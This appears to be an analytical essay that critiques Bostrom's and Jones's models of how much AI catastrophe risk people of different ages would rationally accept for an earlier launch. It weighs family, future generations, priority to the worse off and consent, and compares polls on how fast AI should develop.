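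Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly because the risk in those is low or hard to reduce.

The baseline result doesn't fit Jones's own valuation of life. After adjusting for the ten-year delay, Jones values removing a 1 percent risk at about 1.2 years of income, so removing a third of a percentage point is worth 0.4 years of income. But spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. The model appears to count ten years of lost consumption as if it were only one year.

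With all ten years counted, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above roughly 2.4 percent. The best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. Jones gives that same 15.8 percent for a risk of 1 percent.

Self-interest can therefore still justify enormous spending for someone who accepts Hinton's or Amodei's risk estimates. At a 1 percent risk, it justifies spending only on safety measures much cheaper than the model assumes. Such measures may exist, since the model relies on a guess about what a year's GDP could achieve. A programme that cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would be worthwhile if it cost less than 12 percent of one year's GDP.

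Jones assumes that everyone pays. Someone who donated alone would pay the full cost and share the benefit with the rest of the world, so a selfish person might vote for a safety tax but refuse to donate.

The value of removing a risk also depends on age. If AI brings no extra years of life and each ordinary year is worth $250,000, removing a 1 percent risk that is ten years away is worth about $124,000 to the 20-year-old and less than $2,000 to the 85-year-old. It is worth practically nothing to the patient, who would almost certainly die before then.

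## Count family, other generations and everyone else

Few 85-year-olds care only about themselves. An AI launch early enough to serve a grandparent's own interests could kill a grandchild who would almost certainly have survived a longer wait.

### Grandchildren and ageing parents

To include other people in the delay formula, replace the person's own survival probability with an average over everyone they care about:

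p ≈ 1 − S̄(D) × (1 − q).

Here q is the risk after the wait, and S̄(D) is the average chance of living another D years, with each person weighted by how much they matter to the one deciding.

An 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying within a year would accept up to a 10 percent risk of catastrophe today rather than wait a year for a perfectly safe launch. If a 20-year-old grandchild's survival matters to them as much as their own, the limit falls to about 5 percent. At the average death rate for 85-year-olds of both sexes, the limit falls from about 8 percent to about 4 percent.

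Longer waits show the effect more clearly.

| Whose survival counts equally | Highest risk worth accepting today |
|---|---|
| 85-year-old alone | 78% |
| 85-year-old and one grandchild of 20 | 42% |
| 85-year-old and three grandchildren of 20 | 24% |
| Patient alone | over 99.9% |
| Patient and one child of 20 | 53% |
| Patient and three children of 20 | 29% |
| 20-year-old alone | 6% |
| 20-year-old and two parents of 50 | 9% |
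| 20-year-old, two parents of 50 and a grandparent of 85 | 26% |

*Own calculations for a ten-year wait that would reduce the risk to 5 percent, using the approximate formula and a steady hazard for the patient.*

Concern for a grandchild can also change the best launch date abruptly. Suppose the risk falls 10 percent a year. Starting from 50 percent, the 85-year-old would wait about one year for their own sake and about four if one grandchild counted equally. Starting from 80 percent, counting the grandchild lengthens the wait from four years to about 30. At that level of risk, the grandparent does better to choose the date that suits the grandchild, without expecting to live until the launch.

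When the choice is now or never, counting family makes a large difference only if the gain is modest. If AI added 20 years to both lives, counting the grandchild would lower the 85-year-old's breakeven from 77 to 38 percent. If AI added 1,400 years, the breakeven would fall only from 99.6 to 98 percent, since the grandchild would also gain enormously.

Bostrom accepts that a grandparent might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake. But young people also love parents and grandparents who have less time left, and he thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out. They cancel exactly in the table, where the 20-year-old would accept a risk of up to 6 percent and the 85-year-old up to 78 percent. If each cared about the other as much as about themselves, both would accept up to 42 percent, the average of their separate limits.

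The effects don't cancel if one person cares more about the other. If the grandparent counts the grandchild equally but the grandchild gives the grandparent only a quarter of the weight they give themselves, the grandparent's limit is 42 percent and the grandchild's is 20, and the average drops to 31. Bostrom offers no data on whether old people care more about the young than the young do about them. He is also unsure about the effect of friendship, because the very old have outlived many of their friends and the very young haven't yet made many.

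### No launch date suits everyone

Without such concern, people of different ages want very different launch dates. The next table shows each person's chance of being alive after a successful launch if the risk is 50 percent today and falls 10 percent a year.

| Launch date | 20-year-old | 50-year-old | 85-year-old | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 1 year | 55% | 55% | 51% | 7% |
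| In 9 years | 80% | 77% | 23% | almost 0 |
| In 28 years | 93% | 66% | 0 | 0 |

*Own calculations with US death rates for both sexes combined and a steady hazard for the patient.*

Waiting 28 years instead of launching today raises the 20-year-old's chance by 43 percentage points and reduces the 85-year-old's to zero. The nine-year wait is close to the best one for Bostrom's average person, but it is a poor compromise for the 85-year-old and useless to the patient.

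The 2023 LessWrong post expressing a wish for AGI at the last safe moment described choosing a date as a negotiation over who gets left behind. It suggested that a deal was unlikely because nobody can fairly compensate people who die before the chosen date. It added that those people might try to build AI on their own, but would probably lack the resources.

Society could pay older people for a delay while they are still alive, but the sums would be huge. Suppose AI would add 20 years to an 85-year-old's life, and launching it today carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If the launch waits until after their death, they lose about 15 years of life on average, worth about $3.7 million at the US value of $250,000 per year. If AI would add 1,400 years, the loss is worth about $280 million. Free brain preservation would be a cheaper offer for those who think it might work. Compensation is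 also a problem if AI launches early, since nobody could compensate a 20-year-old killed by the launch.

An average can hide large differences, as a discussion on another forum shows. One commenter posted figures from ChatGPT for the share of people now alive who will have died after each decade. The commenter wanted to show how bad a long delay would be for someone who cares only about existing people.

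| Years from now | Forum figures | Own estimate | People now in their 20s | People now in their 60s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 1% | 25% |
| 20 | 25% | 19% | 4% | 61% |
| 30 | 49% | 31% | 9% | 93% |
| 40 | 74% | 44% | 19% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 86% | 57% | 39% | 100% |

*Share of people who will have died. The last three columns are own rough estimates from the approximate age structure of the world's population. They assume that death rates stay at today's level, with a life expectancy at birth of about 73 years.*

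The forum figures are much too high after the first decade. Half the world's people are younger than about 31, and in 30 years they will be 61 at most. Half of everyone could be dead by then only if almost everyone now over 31 had died.

The commenter concluded that anyone who counts only existing people should accept a 50 percent chance of extinction to avoid a delay of more than about 35 years. With the corrected figures, the threshold is about 45 years. But this is also an average across age groups. Half of the people now in their sixties will be dead in about 17 years, and half of those in their twenties in about 54.

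The same commenter also criticised a rule that would slow AI only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, because someone who accepted a 1 percent risk every year in exchange for speed would have a 63 percent chance of causing extinction within a century. Another participant replied that the gamble need not repeat, since there may be no further trade of this kind once people have safely made the transition to advanced AI. On that participant's estimates of the danger, even the 1 percent rule would justify a delay of around ten years, so caring only about people now alive doesn't necessarily favour haste.

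### Who counts as worse off?

If no date suits everyone, society has to decide whose interests count most. One common principle, prioritarianism, gives extra weight to people who are worse off, even when someone better off would benefit equally. In Bostrom's example, a hundred dollars would be equally useful to a poor person and to a rich person who is out of cash and needs a taxi home. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor person.

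Bostrom argues that this principle favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if AI goes badly and more to gain if it goes well, and the old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds. Bostrom says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so they too have less time to wait.

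The argument becomes less clear when who is worse off depends partly on length of life, because length of life can be measured in several ways. Suppose a society consists of a 20-year-old and an 85-year-old, and gives double weight to whichever is worse off.

| How to judge who is worse off | Who gets double weight | Highest risk worth accepting today |
|---|---|---|
| No priority to either | neither | 42% |
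| Fewer years remaining | 85-year-old | 54% |
| Fewer years already lived | 20-year-old | 30% |
| Shorter total life, at today's death rates | 20-year-old | 30% |
| Shorter total life, if medicine adds over 12 years to the 20-year-old's life | 85-year-old | 54% |

*Own calculations for a ten-year wait that would reduce the risk to 5 percent.*

Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to judge people's claims by how many years they have already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at age 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because they have lived fewer years. He thinks their claims are equal, which is what comparing total years of life implies.

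He then argues that giving priority to people with the shortest total lives also favours speed in rich countries, because those people may be the ones aged around 80. Younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress, and the very oldest have already lived longer than most people ever will. This depends on life expectancy continuing to rise as it has in the past. At 2024 death rates, an American aged 20 can expect to live to about 80, one aged 70 to about 86, and one aged 85 to nearly 92. On those figures the youngest person has the shortest total life, so the same priority favours delay.

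If remaining years matter, the dying patient has the strongest claim. If total years matter, the strength of that claim depends on the patient's age, since a patient of 30 would have an exceptionally short life and one of 90 a long one. The "full cup" view, on which years after about 70 add little, would give priority to the young. Bostrom rejects this view but agrees that it would make the best launch date significantly later.

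If society gives extra weight to old people's interests, and old people care about their grandchildren, some of that extra weight passes to the grandchildren. Bostrom considers this a minor reason for slightly more delay.

His models may mainly reflect the interests of older people and those with diseases such as cancer, rather than those of everyone alive. His basic model gives the whole population a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, which is that of an American aged about 74. Everyone in the model therefore has an old person's reason to hurry, even before he adds any priority for the old and sick.

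### Killing 97 percent so that 3 percent can live for centuries

A different kind of objection to Bostrom's 97 percent breakeven starts from a footnote in the forum version of his paper, which says that the risk of doom can also mean the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One commenter took this literally and compared two deals. In the first, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 percent of people, about 8 billion, certainly die and the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years.

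In Bostrom's simplest model, the two deals are equally good because each person has the same 3 percent chance of a very long life. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the second deal, since the survivors could have children and carry on what people value. The commenter argued that the second deal is plainly horrible, and that the first must therefore be at least as bad.

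Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out much that matters. He suggested two reasons to judge the deals differently. Killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. The second deal also produces an extremely unequal outcome, which some people find objectionable even if everyone started with the same chance.

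The commenter thought the objection also applied to Bostrom's more elaborate models, in which launching is sometimes the best choice even at risks of 20 or 30 percent. That seems right, and Bostrom's second reason does little to defend those models, because the first deal avoids inequality mainly by making it very likely that nobody survives.

The objection doesn't refute the arithmetic for one selfish person. A patient with six months to live might rationally enter a lottery with a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years. The second deal is horrible because it forces billions of people into that lottery, including healthy 20-year-olds who would have had sixty more years.

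### How much does humanity's future matter?

The person-affecting view leaves out everyone who might be born in later centuries. One commenter on the forum version called it a deeply sociopathic basis for society's decisions. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

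Another commenter replied that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. As evidence, this commenter cited falling birth rates around the world, politics that rarely concerns the distant future, and emissions that keep rising despite decades of climate debate. The commenter also cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The first commenter agreed that people value future lives less than present ones, but still thought that people care strongly about humanity's future.

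None of this evidence measures the concern very well. People can have few children and still be horrified at the thought of humanity ending. But the concern needn't be overwhelming to change the result. Write f for how much a person values humanity's long-term survival, where 1 means as much as their own long life after a successful launch. The extra risk worth taking to avoid a wait is then about

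p − q ≈ (1 − S(D)) × (1 − q)/(1 + f).

If the alternative is the ten-year wait that reduces the risk to 5 percent, an f of 1 lowers the highest risk worth accepting today from 78 to 42 percent for the 85-year-old and from over 99.9 to about 53 percent for the patient. If f is 10, the limits are 12 percent for the 85-year-old, 14 percent for the patient and 5 percent for the 20-year-old. All three can then nearly agree on a date, because humanity's future matters equally to each of them and outweighs the differences in their own prospects.

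Concern for future generations also changes the now-or-never choice, where family made little difference. With 1,400 years to gain and an f of 10, all three breakevens are about 9 percent. These figures assume that humanity would survive without AI. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably end humanity anyway, that concern becomes a reason to accept more risk from an AI that could prevent those disasters.

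### Preferences and consent

The paper shocked Häggström, who had regarded Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk. He objects that it counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make the well-being of future people a serious subject. Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions readers may draw. He also thinks researchers are responsible for which analysis they publish first, since the other may come too late. This objection is harder to dismiss because Bostrom admits in the preface to the forum version that the second analysis might never get done.

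Häggström also doubts that people want such a gamble for themselves. He thinks an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He considers it paternalistic to override that reaction on the grounds that people are confused about their true interests, and he rejects such paternalism when it means accepting a 95 percent chance that everyone dies.

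He may be right about the reaction, but it could have several causes. Someone who refuses even a 1 percent risk might value humanity's survival roughly a hundred times as much as their own 1,400 years. They might also see little value in living for centuries, or not believe that AI could make it possible.

Häggström's strongest point is about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a step. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom did address a similar complaint from a commenter on the forum version. He wrote that a heart patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone else can still analyse the risks to inform it. Similarly, one can study how an AI launch would affect people without settling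 who should decide.

That is a reasonable defence of the analysis. But requiring the majority support that Häggström asks for would protect the young from a reckless launch without resolving the conflict between ages. The world's median adult is in their early forties. If the risk falls 10 percent a year, a self-interested person of that age would want to launch today only if the risk were below about 2 percent. At any higher risk, the 85-year-old and the dying patient would probably be outvoted, even if they voted only for their own survival.

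### Do older or seriously ill people want faster AI?

No survey seems to have asked people how much risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a longer life, and then compared the answers by age or health. Surveys also don't seem to have asked seriously ill people whether they want AI to arrive sooner. *Should we build ASI*, a web page by Kruger, presents visitors with a similar choice, offering a 90 percent chance of a world without disease, where people live as long as they like, and a 10 percent chance of extinction. But visitors to a website about superintelligence are not a representative sample.

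Polls on the speed of AI development are the closest substitute, and they offer little evidence that older people want to hurry. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77 percent of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The share was 91 percent among baby boomers, who were then in their sixties and seventies, 77 percent in Generation X, 63 percent among millennials and 74 percent in Generation Z. If people had answered from self-interest alone, the oldest group should have been the least willing to wait. However, the question didn't mention longer lives or extinction, so many respondents may have been thinking of faulty products.

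In a May 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast and 2 percent said too slowly. People aged 65 and over were the most likely to say too fast, at 79 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also found that 2 percent said too slowly.

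A later poll found a different age pattern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 Americans, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. People under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). This fits self-interest better, but young people also have more of their careers ahead of them, so their concern may be partly about jobs. In the May poll, 60 percent of those under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on.

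Age groups differ more clearly in their fear of extinction. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62 percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29 percent of those aged 65 and over. Self-interest would predict this, since the young have more years to lose. But the young also considered extinction more likely, with 30 percent saying humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13 percent of the older group. The question covered every cause of extinction, not just AI.

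Older people may also be less interested in living much longer. Theos' *Science & Religion* (2022), an analysis of British polling, found that 19 percent favoured "scientific immortality" and 60 percent rejected it, with younger people keener than older ones. The answers depend heavily on the wording. Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill* reports a survey of about 900 American adults in which 33 percent would take a pill to live forever at their current age and 42 percent would not. An 85-year-old who took that pill would stay 85 forever, which is much less appealing than rejuvenation.

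The LessWrong post *my hobby running deranged surveys*, about a series of online polls, reports that 66 percent of Americans said yes to a very long life when the question promised perfect health and youth and let them change their minds later. In the same series, 6 percent thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75 percent thought it was a bad one. Many people evidently want a very long life but don't want to get it through superintelligent AI. They may think the risk is too high, or they may doubt that AI would give them the longer life.

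Bostrom warns that what people say they want may not match their narrow self-interest. An old person might ask for a slower pace for a grandchild's sake, because they expect less from AI, or because a selfish answer would look bad. A useful survey would state the risk and the benefit, and ask about age, health and family. It could offer a choice between launching AI today at a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and launching it in ten years at 5 percent. A purely selfish 85-year-old should choose today, but one who cares as much about three 20-year-old grandchildren as about themselves should choose to wait.
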